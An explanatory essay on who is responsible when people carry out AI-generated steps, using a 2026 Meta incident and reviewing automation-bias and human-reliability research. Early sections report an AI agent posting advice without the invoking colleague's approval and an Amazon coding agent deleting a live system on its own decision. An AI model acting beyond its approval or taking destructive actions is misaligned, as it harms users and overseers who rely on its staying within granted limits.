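# Responsibility When People Carry Out Procedures Generated by AI

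## Who does what when a person carries out a machine's steps

People in many lines of work carry out steps that a machine has selected, computed or written. Pilots follow checklists that the aircraft's computer brings up, nurses give doses that hospital software has calculated, and software engineers type in fixes from a language model, a program that has learned to write text from large amounts of existing text. If a step is wrong and the person carries it out, that person has acted on the machine's error. Ordinary thinking about responsibility, in both ethics and law, starts from someone who both decides and acts, so it does not readily settle who should answer for any resulting harm.

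### The incident at Meta

In March 2026 an engineer at Meta asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague set an AI agent, a language model that can act through software tools, to analyse it. The Information, citing internal messages and an incident report, wrote that the agent then posted an answer without the colleague's approval. The answer was wrong. The engineer followed it, and for about two hours Meta staff could see company and user data that they had no permission to see (Down, *Meta AI agent’s instruction causes large sensitive data leak to employees*, 2026). Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said that no user data had been "mishandled". The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that there was no evidence of anyone exploiting the access.

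Meta said publicly that the engineer could have caught the mistake. Spokesperson Tracy Clayton told The Verge that the incident would not have happened "had the engineer that acted on that known better, or did other checks," a remark first reported in *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). Clayton added that the agent had only answered a question, and that the employee dealing with it (presumably the same engineer) knew it was a bot, as shown by a disclaimer in the footer and the employee's own reply in the thread. The company stressed to the Guardian that a human could also give wrong advice. However, according to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, Meta's internal report mentioned additional issues behind the breach but did not specify them.

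The people, the software and the company in this story fill five roles:

- The *executor* is the person who carries out the steps. Here that is the engineer with the question.
- The *procedure generator* is the system that selects, computes or writes the steps, so the agent.
- The *deployer* is the organisation that puts the generator to work and sets the rules for following it.
- The *maker* designs and builds the generator.
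- The *invoker* is the person who sets the generator going on a particular occasion, here the colleague.

Meta's case is simpler than most because the company was both deployer and maker, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* lists it as both. A hospital usually buys its dosing software from another firm, so the maker knows little about the ward and the hospital knows little about the code. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) says that once people rely on such systems for recommendations, it may become unclear how to divide responsibility among developers, deployers and end users. That list makes it easy to forget the invoker, who may not be the executor. The executor at Meta did not choose to consult a machine. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, the engineer had posted the question hoping for advice from colleagues.

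Amazon had a similar case at about the same time. It said that one of several outages of its shopping site involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company blamed "user error", described the cause as "unrelated to AI", and acknowledged that its own systems had let the error spread further than it should have. The claim that AI was unrelated is hard to reconcile with the engineer's use of an AI tool's advice. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reported the company's account alongside internal documents obtained by CNBC, in which a senior vice president acknowledged that Amazon had not fully established "best practices and safeguards" for generative AI.

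In an earlier outage at Amazon's cloud division, in December 2025, a coding agent called Kiro deleted a live system to rebuild it. Information Age reports that the company blamed human error for that outage too, but the case had no executor, because the agent acted on its own decision without a person in between.

### Where the step comes from

How much an executor can check depends on how the generator arrived at the step.

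Some generators *select* a procedure that people wrote beforehand. When a sensor in an airliner detects an engine fire, the cockpit display can bring up the engine-fire checklist. A faulty sensor can bring up the wrong checklist, but the crew can compare the warning with other instruments, and specialists have already checked every line of the text.

Others *compute* a step from data. A common rule for insulin at mealtimes adds an amount for the food to an amount for blood sugar that is already too high:

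dose = (carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate ratio) + (blood glucose − target) ÷ correction factor

Suppose a patient is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate and needs one unit of insulin for every 10 grams. The patient's blood glucose is 220 mg/dL, the target is 120, and one unit lowers it by 50. The formula gives 60 ÷ 10 + 100 ÷ 50 = 8 units. If someone has entered the carbohydrate ratio as 5 instead of 10, the formula is still correct but gives 14 units, and the number on the screen looks just as trustworthy. A nurse who can see the inputs can redo the calculation, and one who knows the patient may notice that 14 units is a lot.

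A language model writes new steps, so the executor may have no handbook to check them against and no calculation to repeat. The executor then has to judge the content of the step itself, which takes the very knowledge that someone lacked when they asked the model. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) names two differences from older automated advice: the model's advice comes with a fluent explanation, which makes it more credible, and the same model can advise on very different subjects. An executor who has found the model reliable on one subject has therefore learned rather little about how reliable it will be on the next. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist whom Down interviewed, pointed out that an engineer who has worked somewhere for two years has a sense of which systems affect customers and what downtime costs. An agent has none of this context unless someone puts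 it into the prompt, and even then it fades.

The kinds mix in practice. Amazon's tool wrote new advice, but the fault lay in an old wiki page. An engineer who read only the advice had less chance of noticing the page's age than one who opened the page.

The difference matters for responsibility because it changes how many people have looked at the step before the executor does. Someone approved the words of the checklist, and someone approved the insulin formula, though not the figure of 14. No one approves a language model's individual step unless the deployer arranges for it, so the executor may be the first person to consider whether it is safe. Meta's engineer seems to have been in that position, since the colleague had not approved the post.

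### Advice, instruction and command

The executor can ignore *advice* without giving a reason. The executor is expected to follow an *instruction* and to explain any departure from it. The executor must obey a *mandatory command* unless the rule itself allows an exception. An order from an aircraft's collision-avoidance system to climb or descend can be a mandatory command.

Which of these a step is depends on the deployer's rules and on what happens to people who depart from them, not on the wording on the screen. A polite suggestion to lower a dose is close to a command if the hospital disciplines every nurse who ignores it.

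An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes open-loop systems, which recommend actions that the user may or may not take, from closed-loop systems, which make decisions and act on them without human oversight. A mandatory command fits neither description well, because a human is involved, but mainly to carry it out.

Word choice can prejudge the question of blame. Down wrote that the agent "instructed" the engineer, while Clayton spoke of a response to a question. Clayton's description is probably better, since the press accounts mention no rule at Meta that made the advice the engineer followed mandatory.

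### Automation bias

One possible explanation for why a competent person would carry out a wrong step is *automation bias*, which means relying on a machine's cue instead of checking other available information. It leads to two kinds of mistake. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the machine did not point it out, as when a driver reverses into a low post because the parking sensor gave no warning, though a glance in the mirror would have shown the post. A *commission error* is carrying out a wrong machine instruction without checking it, or despite contrary evidence. For example, a driver might follow a navigation system's instruction to turn left and enter a one-way street the wrong way, past a sign in plain view.

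People have made both errors in experiments with older automation, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of automation bias with current AI too, including in medical diagnosis. According to the report, the bias's size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable users are.

The Meta incident looks like a commission error, but whether it was one depends on what the engineer did between reading the post and acting on it, which no public account describes. Someone who runs a sensible test, gets a reassuring result and then carries out a wrong step has made a mistake, but not a commission error. Clayton's remark about "other checks" suggests that the engineer skipped something, but it is unclear what that was or whether it would have exposed the fault.

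### What "responsible" can mean

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several senses of "responsibility" with a story about a sea captain, which Karin Boxer examines in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain had *role responsibility* for the safety of his passengers and crew because that was his job. He got drunk every night of the voyage and had *causal responsibility* for the loss of the ship, since his conduct brought it about. A storm can also be responsible in this sense, and the captain himself said that the winter storms were. Courts held him *legally responsible*, convicting him of negligence and making him liable for the loss of life and property. He was also *morally responsible* for the deaths, meaning that he deserved blame for them. Hart also used the word for the capacity to understand what norms require and to control one's conduct accordingly.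 This last sense is at stake when philosophers ask whether a computer could itself be responsible.

Legal and moral responsibility often differ. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, gives the example of a guest who carelessly knocks over a valuable vase. The guest is morally to blame but has not committed criminal damage under English law, which requires intention or recklessness. Conversely, a court can convict a person of some offences even if that person could not reasonably have known the relevant facts.

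*Accountability* is the duty to answer for an outcome, and it comes before blame. Duff notes that if someone drives into a parked car, the owner can expect an explanation straight away, before anyone knows whether the driver was at fault. The driver avoids blame only by giving a good answer, such as that the steering failed without warning. On this account, Meta's engineer clearly has to answer for the outcome, but it does not yet follow that the engineer is to blame.

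Clayton's remark is also only a claim about causes, although it sounds like more. It says that another check would have prevented the breach. Similar claims about other people are just as plausible. If Meta had built the agent so that it could not post without approval, the wrong answer would not have reached the forum in that way. If the company's systems had required a second person to confirm changes to data access, the error might have stopped there. The philosopher John Ladd, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that finding one person responsible does not relieve anyone else of responsibility.

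Meta also argued that a human could have given the same bad advice. That is true, but a human adviser would also have been answerable for it, and Meta could have asked them why they posted an untested fix. Because the advice came from an agent, nobody owes that explanation unless the person who invoked the agent or the company takes it on.

### Whether the engineer was to blame

Philosophers disagree about much of moral responsibility, but most accounts share three conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012). The person must have had some control over the outcome, must have known or been able to consider the possible consequences of their action, and must have been free to act otherwise. In a workplace, being free to act otherwise means having a real alternative.

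The engineer controlled the act, since nothing happened until the engineer made the change. It is less clear how far the engineer controlled the outcome, because other people set up the systems that determine how much data one wrong change can expose and for how long. The "additional issues" in Meta's internal report may well be problems with such systems.

The engineer also seems to have had real alternatives, such as waiting, asking a colleague or trying the fix somewhere harmless first. Pressure to work fast with AI tools can narrow such options even without a formal order, but there is no published evidence about what pressure this engineer was under.

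That leaves knowledge, and here the case against the engineer is weaker than Clayton made it sound. The engineer could know that a bot wrote the advice without knowing that it was wrong, let alone that following it would expose user data. The phrase "known better" itself suggests that the engineer did not know. Philosophers disagree about whether such ignorance excuses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes one possible view that people are blameworthy only if they were aware of doing wrong, and another that the capacity to become aware is enough. If blame requires awareness, nothing in the published accounts supports blaming the engineer. If the capacity is enough, blame depends largely on whether an ordinary test would have revealed the exposure, whether Meta expected a test before a change of this sort, and how often the agent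 had been right before.

O'Reilly's point about context is a reason to expect the engineer to make the check, since the engineer may have had local knowledge that the agent lacked. But this engineer was asking for help, which suggests that that knowledge was not enough for this problem. Someone in that position can fairly owe an explanation and still be what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*, a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control.

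## Why people carry out steps that are wrong

No public account shows what Meta's engineer looked at before making the change. Experiments can provide some evidence of what people check before acting on a machine's output, because the experimenter controls that output, knows what else people could have consulted, and can often record whether they did. NASA was running such experiments with airline crews by 1990, and other researchers have since run similar ones with students, process-control tasks and language models.

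### From the cue to the act

The executor receives a wrong step as a cue, such as a warning light, a message or a number. Without the machine, the executor would have to search for information by reading the gauges, listening to the engine or asking a colleague. The cue arrives before this search and looks like the answer, so the executor may never search. The executor then carries out the step without checking contrary evidence that may be easy to check, or after giving that evidence too little weight.

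*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) describes an experiment in which professional pilots flew a simulator whose computer falsely reported an engine fire. A real fire would normally show on other indicators too, and according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the researchers had reminded the pilots of five of them. The pilots themselves believed that without such signs it would be safer to leave the engine running, yet all of them shut it down in response to the false warning.

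Afterwards, 67% of the pilots remembered supporting evidence that had not been there. An executor who says "I checked, and the other signs agreed" may therefore be sincere but wrong. To decide who was at fault, an investigator needs a record of what the instruments showed.

### Twelve crews and a bird strike

The most quoted figures in this field come from *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), in which 75% of crews with an automated checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of crews with a paper one. Each group had only four crews.

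The simulator flights compared three checklists, described in *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991). One was on paper. A "manual-sensed" electronic version required a pilot to touch each item, and the computer then verified it. An "automatic-sensed" version marked completed items without waiting for a pilot to acknowledge them. Segal (1994), who reanalysed the video recordings in *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications*, reports that the automatic version could sense about 70% of the items.

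Just after take-off on the last flight, the crews hit birds. A fire warning came on for nine seconds, with no other sign of fire. Both engines had lost performance, but the right one was much worse affected and gave very little thrust. Three of the four crews with the automatic checklist shut down the left engine, as did two of the four with the manual electronic version and one of the four with paper. One of the automatic-checklist crews restarted the engine immediately.

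Segal points out that the original analysis included no rigorous statistical test. A simple test gives only weak evidence that the checklist mattered. Suppose the checklist made no difference and four of the eight crews in the paper and automatic groups were going to shut down the engine anyway. Chance alone would then put at least three of those four in the automatic group 17 times out of 70, or about 24% of the time.

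Other measures from the same flights are mixed. An experienced pilot in the cockpit gave the automatic-checklist crews the highest overall ratings for communication and decision making, but two observers who later watched the videos found no systematic difference between the groups. Mosier and her colleagues counted fewer pieces of information in the conversations of crews with more automated checklists, while Segal found little difference in how often the crews talked. If both are right, the automation changed what the crews talked about rather than how much they talked. That would fit Mosier and her colleagues' conclusion that such checklists discourage crews from gathering information, which is plausible, but twelve crews are weak evidence on their own.

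### What the aid gained and what it cost

A larger experiment, which Skitka reported to NASA in *Automation*, included a comparison group that worked without an automated aid. Eighty undergraduates performed a computer task that resembled flying. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and several gauges, and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. There were 100 such events over eight sessions of just over eight minutes each.

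Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended which button to press. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong recommendation on six others. Skitka had told these students that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always accurate, so anyone who noticed a conflict knew to trust them over the aid.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Almost a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

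Yet the aided students did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. The scores break down as follows:

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid worked properly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 12 on which it failed | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Aided students gave about eleven more correct responses than unaided students where the aid worked and about six fewer where it failed. Skitka observes that the aided students were almost exactly as reliable as the aid itself, which was right on 88 of 100 events, so they did little checking of their own.

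The students' reliance was understandable, since it helped them on average, but they could have done better still by checking the gauges. These were on the same screen and stayed in the danger zone for ten seconds, which left some time to glance at one before pressing the button. The students were also novices with nothing at stake, although the professional pilots in the false-fire experiment made the same kind of commission error.

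### Not looking, or not believing

Skitka tried to find out whether people who follow a wrong directive overlook the contrary evidence or see it and follow the machine anyway. Seventy students read a scenario in which they imagined flying a twin-engine aircraft after a loud bang. They read that the computer recommended shutting down engine 1, while the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges.

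The preference for the machine disappeared. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), the average was 0.01, and students mostly went with whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concludes that commission errors come mainly from failing to check. That inference is reasonable, but the scenario also removed the workload and gave students exact reliability figures, which a working pilot hardly ever has. The students weighed conflicting evidence well, but they might not do so in a busy cockpit.

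Two further scenarios complicate the idea of automation bias, because students tended to favour whichever source called for action over the one that implied nothing was wrong. When the computer at an imaginary nuclear plant recommended an emergency shutdown, students leaned towards the computer (+0.36). When the gauges pointed to a shutdown and the computer reported no problem, they leaned towards the gauges by about as much (−0.38). Students deciding whether to stop a car with possible engine trouble also favoured action, at least when stopping was safe.

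In many of the earlier experiments, the machine prompted people to act when the instruments implied that no action was needed. Some of the apparent deference to the machine may therefore have been a preference for acting under uncertainty. The response to a fire warning is a likely example, since shutting down the engine feels cautious even when it is the dangerous choice.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) suggests that people sometimes accept a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid even after opening the readings that contradict it. Operators in a simulated life-support system for a space capsule had to click on a tank, flow meter or graph to see its reading for ten seconds, so the researchers could tell which readings each operator had opened. In earlier experiments with the same kind of task, between 21% and 75% of participants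 accepted a wrong diagnosis from the aid, and most of these had not opened all the readings needed to verify it. But the paper's second experiment suggested that some operators discounted the contradictory readings, while others apparently looked at them without taking them in.

That last possibility is awkward for a deployer who relies on logs. A record that a nurse or engineer opened the right screen shows that the information was available to them, and perhaps that they tried to check, but not that they noticed the conflict.

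### Effort, trust and shared responsibility

Researchers have proposed three causes of this behaviour, and they probably work together.

One reason is that people save effort. Checking takes time and attention, and if the machine is usually right, most checks turn up nothing. In the space-capsule task, an operator had to open two to four readings to verify most diagnoses while doing other work. But people's own reports show little sign of this saving. Skitka's aided students rated the task as no easier than unaided students did, said they had put in just as much effort, and were no better at tracking the target. Those who made more commission errors tended to find the task less difficult, the opposite of what one would expect if overload led people to follow wrong directives.

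Another reason is trust in the machine. Students who believed that following the aid made them more accurate committed more errors of both kinds, with a correlation of 0.59 for commission errors (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The students followed most of the aid's wrong directives, but blind faith is a poor description of them, because on average they thought it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%.

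Skitka's other evidence on perceived reliability is hard to use because the figures and the text conflict. In the figures, students who thought that the aid gave more wrong directives followed fewer of them, as one would expect if trust matters, but the text describes the opposite relationship. There is better evidence on the experience of failure. Manzey and colleagues report that people who had never seen an aid fail checked it less thoroughly, and in their own second experiment a failure changed behaviour more than a run of correct advice did. This is a problem for reliable aids, because people have fewer chances to learn caution when errors are rare.

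The third cause is a feeling that the machine shares the responsibility. Skitka asked students whether the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the map and gauges. Agreement correlated with commission errors at 0.66, the strongest relationship in the study. People also often make less effort when they share responsibility for a task with other people. In one experiment that Skitka cites, groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone when they had to spot brief flashes on a screen.

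The correlation does not show whether the feeling of shared responsibility or the lack of checking came first. The students answered after the task, and someone who had pressed whatever button the aid recommended might well conclude afterwards that the aid had been in charge. If the feeling does come first, people check less because they feel that the machine is partly responsible, while their employer may hold them responsible because they were supposed to check it. The next section discusses whether making people accountable, training them or adding a second person helps.

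### Telling people what is wrong or what to do

A *status display* shows the user what the situation is, and a *command display* shows the user what to do about it. "Command" refers here only to the content of the message, and a pilot may be free to ignore a command display.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, compared status and command displays by testing pilots who met ice in a simulator. The status display showed where the ice was, and the command display also recommended what to do. Ice on the wings or the tailplane can make an aircraft stall, meaning that the affected surface no longer produces the lift it should, but the two kinds of stall need opposite responses. After a wing stall the pilot lowers the nose and adds power, which can make a tailplane stall worse.

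Pilots did better with either display than with no aid when the display was correct, and worse when it was wrong. Many followed wrong advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary of the results, wrong advice did more harm with the command display. This may be because a pilot with a status display still has to choose a response, and could notice while choosing that the diagnosis does not fit.

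But when McGuirl and Sarter (2006) returned to the icing task in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, they did not reproduce the difference between the displays. Manzey and colleagues' first experiment also found a similar degree of automation bias with three different aids. Fifty-six engineering students ran the space-capsule system, some without help and others with one of the aids. One aid only diagnosed faults, another also listed the necessary actions, and the third carried out the whole repair once the operator confirmed it.

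The rest of the literature is also mixed. Rovira and colleagues, in work that Manzey's paper reviews, found that wrong advice did the most damage when an aid recommended a single best decision. Lorenz and colleagues found that operators checked more when the aid would act by itself unless they stopped it, though differences in time pressure make that result hard to interpret.

Withholding the recommended action may help, but a deployer should not count on it, because a diagnosis often implies its own response. A trained pilot who mistakenly accepts a diagnosis of tailplane icing already knows what to do next.

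### How often the machine has to be right

The icing study also allows a rough calculation of when an aid is worth having. Pilots stalled in 18.08% of encounters when the advice was correct, 30.00% when they had no advice, and 88.89% when the advice was wrong. Let *p* be the share of occasions on which the aid is right. The aid breaks even when the stall rate with it equals the rate without it:

18.08*p* + 88.89(1 − *p*) = 30.00

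*p* = (88.89 − 30.00) ÷ (88.89 − 18.08) = 58.89 ÷ 70.81 ≈ 0.83

The aid must therefore be right at least about 83% of the time to help. If it is right 90% of the time, the expected stall rate falls to about 25%. If it is right 75% of the time, the rate rises to about 36%, and the pilots would be better off without it.

The break-even point is this high because wrong advice did much more harm than correct advice did good. Correct advice prevented about 12 stalls per 100 encounters, while wrong advice caused about 59. The break-even point was similar for the students in Skitka's study. The aid raised their success rate by about 13 percentage points on events it handled properly and lowered it by about 52 on events it did not, so it had to be right roughly 80% of the time to break even.

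These figures should not become a general standard. The calculation assumes that pilots would follow a poor aid as readily as a good one, but they might learn to distrust it, which would lower the break-even point. It also counts all errors as equally serious, so an aid that prevents ten minor mistakes and causes one fatal one can pass the test even though it does more harm than good.

With an aid that is right 90% of the time, about 9 of the 25 expected stalls per 100 encounters would come after wrong advice. A deployer can foresee this from test data and may reasonably install the aid anyway, because it reduces the total number of stalls. The pilot in one of those nine cases knows only what the display recommends on that occasion. It would be odd for the deployer to take credit for the reduction and then treat each of the nine stalls as purely the pilot's failure.

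### What electronic checklists prevent

Paper checklists have a serious weakness of their own, because they give no warning when someone skips a line. The bird-strike experiment therefore doesn't show that airlines should have kept them.

In Detroit in 1987, an airline crew skipped the taxi checklist, went on to the next one, and took off without setting the flaps. The crash killed 154 people on board and two on the ground. Boorman (2001), in *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists*, explains how the Boeing 777's electronic checklist would probably have prevented these mistakes. It always displays the next checklist that is due, so the crew would have seen the taxi checklist when they called for the one after it. The flaps item would have stayed incomplete until sensors detected that the flaps were in position. The system also keeps the crew's place if they stop partway through a checklist.

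Boorman tried to estimate how many accidents such a system could prevent. Two Boeing employees examined 81 accidents from 1978 to 2001. For each, they estimated the probability that a checklist error had occurred and the probability that, if it had, an electronic checklist would have prevented the accident. Multiplying the two gives a fraction of a prevented accident, so probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 would count as 0.4. The fractions added up to about 15 prevented accidents for the 777's system and about 8 for a simpler version with no connection to the aircraft's sensors.

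Boorman acknowledges that the two raters were not impartial, since both worked on the checklist or trained pilots to use it. The method also favors the electronic checklist, because it counts past accidents that the checklist would have prevented but cannot count new ones that it might cause. Myers (2016), in *Commercial Aircraft Electronic Checklists*, cites a Boeing simulator study that found 46% fewer errors with electronic checklists than with paper ones, but Boeing never published it. Even allowing generously for these weaknesses, the reduction in skipped steps is credible, because the mechanism is simple and addresses errors that have killed people.

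The two bodies of evidence are compatible because an electronic checklist is good at making sure that a crew completes a procedure, while the crews in the bird-strike experiment had to decide whether a procedure was right for the situation. When the 777 detects a fault, it queues the matching checklist, which stops a hurried pilot from picking the wrong one off a menu. But if the fault message is false, the same feature gives the crew a wrong procedure, complete and in the right order. Myers lists dependence on the automation among the remaining problems, along with situations that no checklist covers.

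### Wrong advice from language models

Pilots and students in the older experiments could compare the machine's cue with a gauge, but people who follow a language model's advice often have no such check. It is unclear whether the old pattern still holds for them.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reported an early sign that AI can lead skilled people to wrong answers. Management consultants worked on a business problem that GPT-4, a model far weaker than current ones, tended to get wrong. About 84% of consultants working alone reached the correct answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those using the model. The task was close to their normal work, and they had the data they needed to find the error.

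Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, came closer to the design of the older experiments by controlling when the machine was wrong. Across three experiments, 1,372 people solved reasoning puzzles in which a wrong answer comes easily to mind. Some could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than without an assistant when the assistant was right, and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. When people consulted the assistant and it gave a wrong answer, they adopted that answer about four times in five. Access to the assistant also made people more confident, even on puzzles they got wrong.

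The effects run in the same direction as in Skitka's study and the icing study, but the balance is different. With a gain of 25 points from right advice and a loss of 15 from wrong advice, the assistant would break even if it were right only 15 ÷ (25 + 15) = 37.5% of the time. This is because people did badly on these puzzles without help, so wrong advice could turn fewer right answers into wrong ones. A pilot who can usually handle an icing encounter alone needs a much better adviser than a person who is already likely to get the answer wrong. The same model can therefore help a novice and harm an expert, which deployers will miss if they measure only the model's accuracy.

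Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied how explanations affected 308 people who answered questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether correct or not, even though an explanation gives people something to check. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

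The result makes sense because an explanation comes from the same model as the answer, whereas a gauge has its own sensor and its reading can contradict the warning computer. A mistaken model can therefore produce both a mistaken answer and a persuasive defence of it. An executor who reads the explanation carefully may feel that they have checked the step when they have only read the model's argument for it. A source at least lets them check the step against something outside the model, provided that they open it.

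## What a human check catches, and what makes it catch more

After opening a source, the person carrying out the procedure still has to notice that the source conflicts with the model's advice, work out which of the two is wrong, and, if it is the advice, decline to follow it. A second reviewer or a reminder to verify helps only if it addresses the stage where checks fail.

### What it takes to stop an error

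*Detection* is noticing that something may be wrong, *diagnosis* is working out what it is, and *correction* is stopping or replacing the step. One of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's methods for estimating the probability of human error similarly treats detection, understanding, decision-making and execution as separate functions.

Small losses at each stage add up. If an executor notices 80% of wrong steps, correctly diagnoses 90% of those, and stops 90% of the ones diagnosed, the executor catches 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 65%, of the wrong steps.

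To get through all three stages, an executor needs:

- a sign that something is wrong. An insulin dose of 9 units instead of 8 gives a nurse almost none.
- other information to compare with the step, such as a gauge, a patient's chart or a colleague who knows the system.
- the skill to interpret that information.
- time to look before the step is due.
- authority to stop. Someone who has found the error but may not depart from the procedure can only report it.

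Even all five are not enough. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine after a false fire warning had the instruments and training to recognize that the warning was false.

Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, give an example of how the size of an apparent fault affects whether a person notices an error. A technician has set up the test equipment wrongly, so three correct instrument settings in a row appear to need adjusting. If the apparent fault is small, they estimate, the technician adjusts the first setting without suspicion and becomes suspicious at the second nine times in ten. If it is large, the technician becomes suspicious at the first setting nine times in ten, and at the second in 99% of the remaining cases. The technician therefore spoils all three settings one time in ten after a small setup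 error, but only one time in a thousand after a large one. These figures are the judgement of two experienced analysts, not measurements, but it is hard to dispute that people are more likely to notice a large deviation, and small ones can also cause harm.

### Rare errors

Swain and Guttmann also drew on studies of factory inspectors, who found between 30% and 90% of defects. Inspectors did worse when 1% or fewer of the items were defective, when they only watched instead of taking part in the work, and when they had to look for several kinds of defect at once. An executor who reviews the output of a good language model works under much the same three conditions.

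The psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner measured how a target's rarity affects whether people find it in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005). People searching cluttered images missed the target 7% of the time when half the images contained one, and 30% of the time when only 1% did. When targets are rare, people give up the search sooner, because "nothing there" is nearly always the correct answer.

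A more accurate generator still leads to fewer missed errors, but the improvement is smaller than its error rate suggests. In that experiment, people missed 3.5 targets per 100 images when half the images contained targets, and 0.3 per 100 when 1% did. Making targets fifty times rarer therefore reduced misses only about twelvefold.

False alarms make the problem worse. If a checker reviews 1,000 procedures, 20 of them wrong, and stops 70% of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones, that makes 14 justified stops and about 20 mistaken ones. If the generator improves until only 2 procedures in 1,000 are wrong, the same checker makes one or two justified stops and still about 20 mistaken ones. That record gives the checker some reason to doubt their own suspicions and colleagues waiting for the work some reason to be impatient.

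### One check and two

The number of wrong procedures that get past a check is the total number of wrong procedures multiplied by the miss rate, the share of them the checker misses. If 20 of 1,000 procedures are wrong and the checker misses 30% of the wrong ones, 6 get through (20 × 0.3).

A second checker with the same miss rate would reduce this to 20 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 1.8, but only if the second check is an *independent check*, meaning it is no more likely to miss an error because the first check missed it. Checks by people who work together are seldom independent. A checker who sees a colleague's signature expects the work to be right, and Swain and Guttmann warn that such a checker often misses even an error in plain view.

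Their handbook therefore defines five levels of dependence between one human action and the next. Let *k* be the second checker's ordinary miss rate. The formulas, which Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, reproduce, give the miss rate for errors that the first checker has already missed:

| Dependence | Second checker's miss rate | When *k* = 30% | Errors that escape, out of 20 |
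|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 30% | 1.8 |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*) ÷ 20 | 33.5% | 2.0 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*) ÷ 7 | 40% | 2.4 |
| High | (1 + *k*) ÷ 2 | 65% | 3.9 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 6.0 |

Each formula raises the miss rate from *k* towards 1, by a twentieth of the gap for low dependence, a seventh for moderate and half for high. Swain and Guttmann recommend assuming high dependence when several people check the same routine task in turn, and giving no credit for a third checker. With high dependence, the second checker in the example catches about 2 of the 6 remaining errors, while an independent one would catch about 4.

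When two checkers tend to miss the same errors, the share of errors that gets past both rises by a larger factor if the checkers are good. If each misses only 1% of errors, two independent checkers let through 1 error in 10,000, while two highly dependent ones let through about 50 in 10,000. An organisation that multiplies the two miss rates together is assuming independence, and can easily underestimate the errors that get through by a factor of fifty.

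The handbook's figures suggest that a second checker's salary would be better spent on having one checker take measurements. Swain and Guttmann estimate that someone checking another person's work misses about 20% of errors without a checklist, 10% with one, and 1% when taking a measurement or doing something similarly active. Two people who look over the work with a checklist and high dependence would miss 0.1 × 0.55 = 5.5% of errors, more than one person who measures. These figures also come from judgement, supported by the factory studies, and the handbook gives them wide margins of error.

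### Where dependence comes from

Checks can be dependent because colleagues influence each other, but a shared source of error is harder to remove. Swain and Guttmann give the example of a tax return. A person who adds a column of figures from top to bottom, then checks it the same way, is likely to repeat any slip. Adding from the bottom up is better, and starting afresh the next day is better still. But a person who has misread an ambiguous instruction will probably misread it again the next day. And a tax firm given an incorrect but believable record of expenses has no way of noticing the error. The insulin calculation has the same weakness, since a nurse who carefully redoes the sum with the wrong carbohydrate ratio will get the same wrong dose.

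Two checkers' misses can also be dependent even if the checkers never meet. Suppose 10 of the 20 wrong procedures each contain an easy error, which any checker misses 10% of the time, and the other 10 each contain a hard one, which any checker misses 50% of the time. The average miss rate is still 30%, but two checkers working separately will let through 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.6 errors, not 1.8, because the errors the first checker misses are mostly the hard ones.

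Swain and Guttmann describe an experiment in an electronics plant that fits this pattern. The first inspection found 45% of the defects and the next two found about 15% more each, for a total of 75%. Three independent inspections that each found 45% of the remaining defects would have found 83%. Inspections after the sixth found essentially nothing new. The inspectors knew they were in an experiment and took it as a challenge, so ordinary repeat checks are probably worse.

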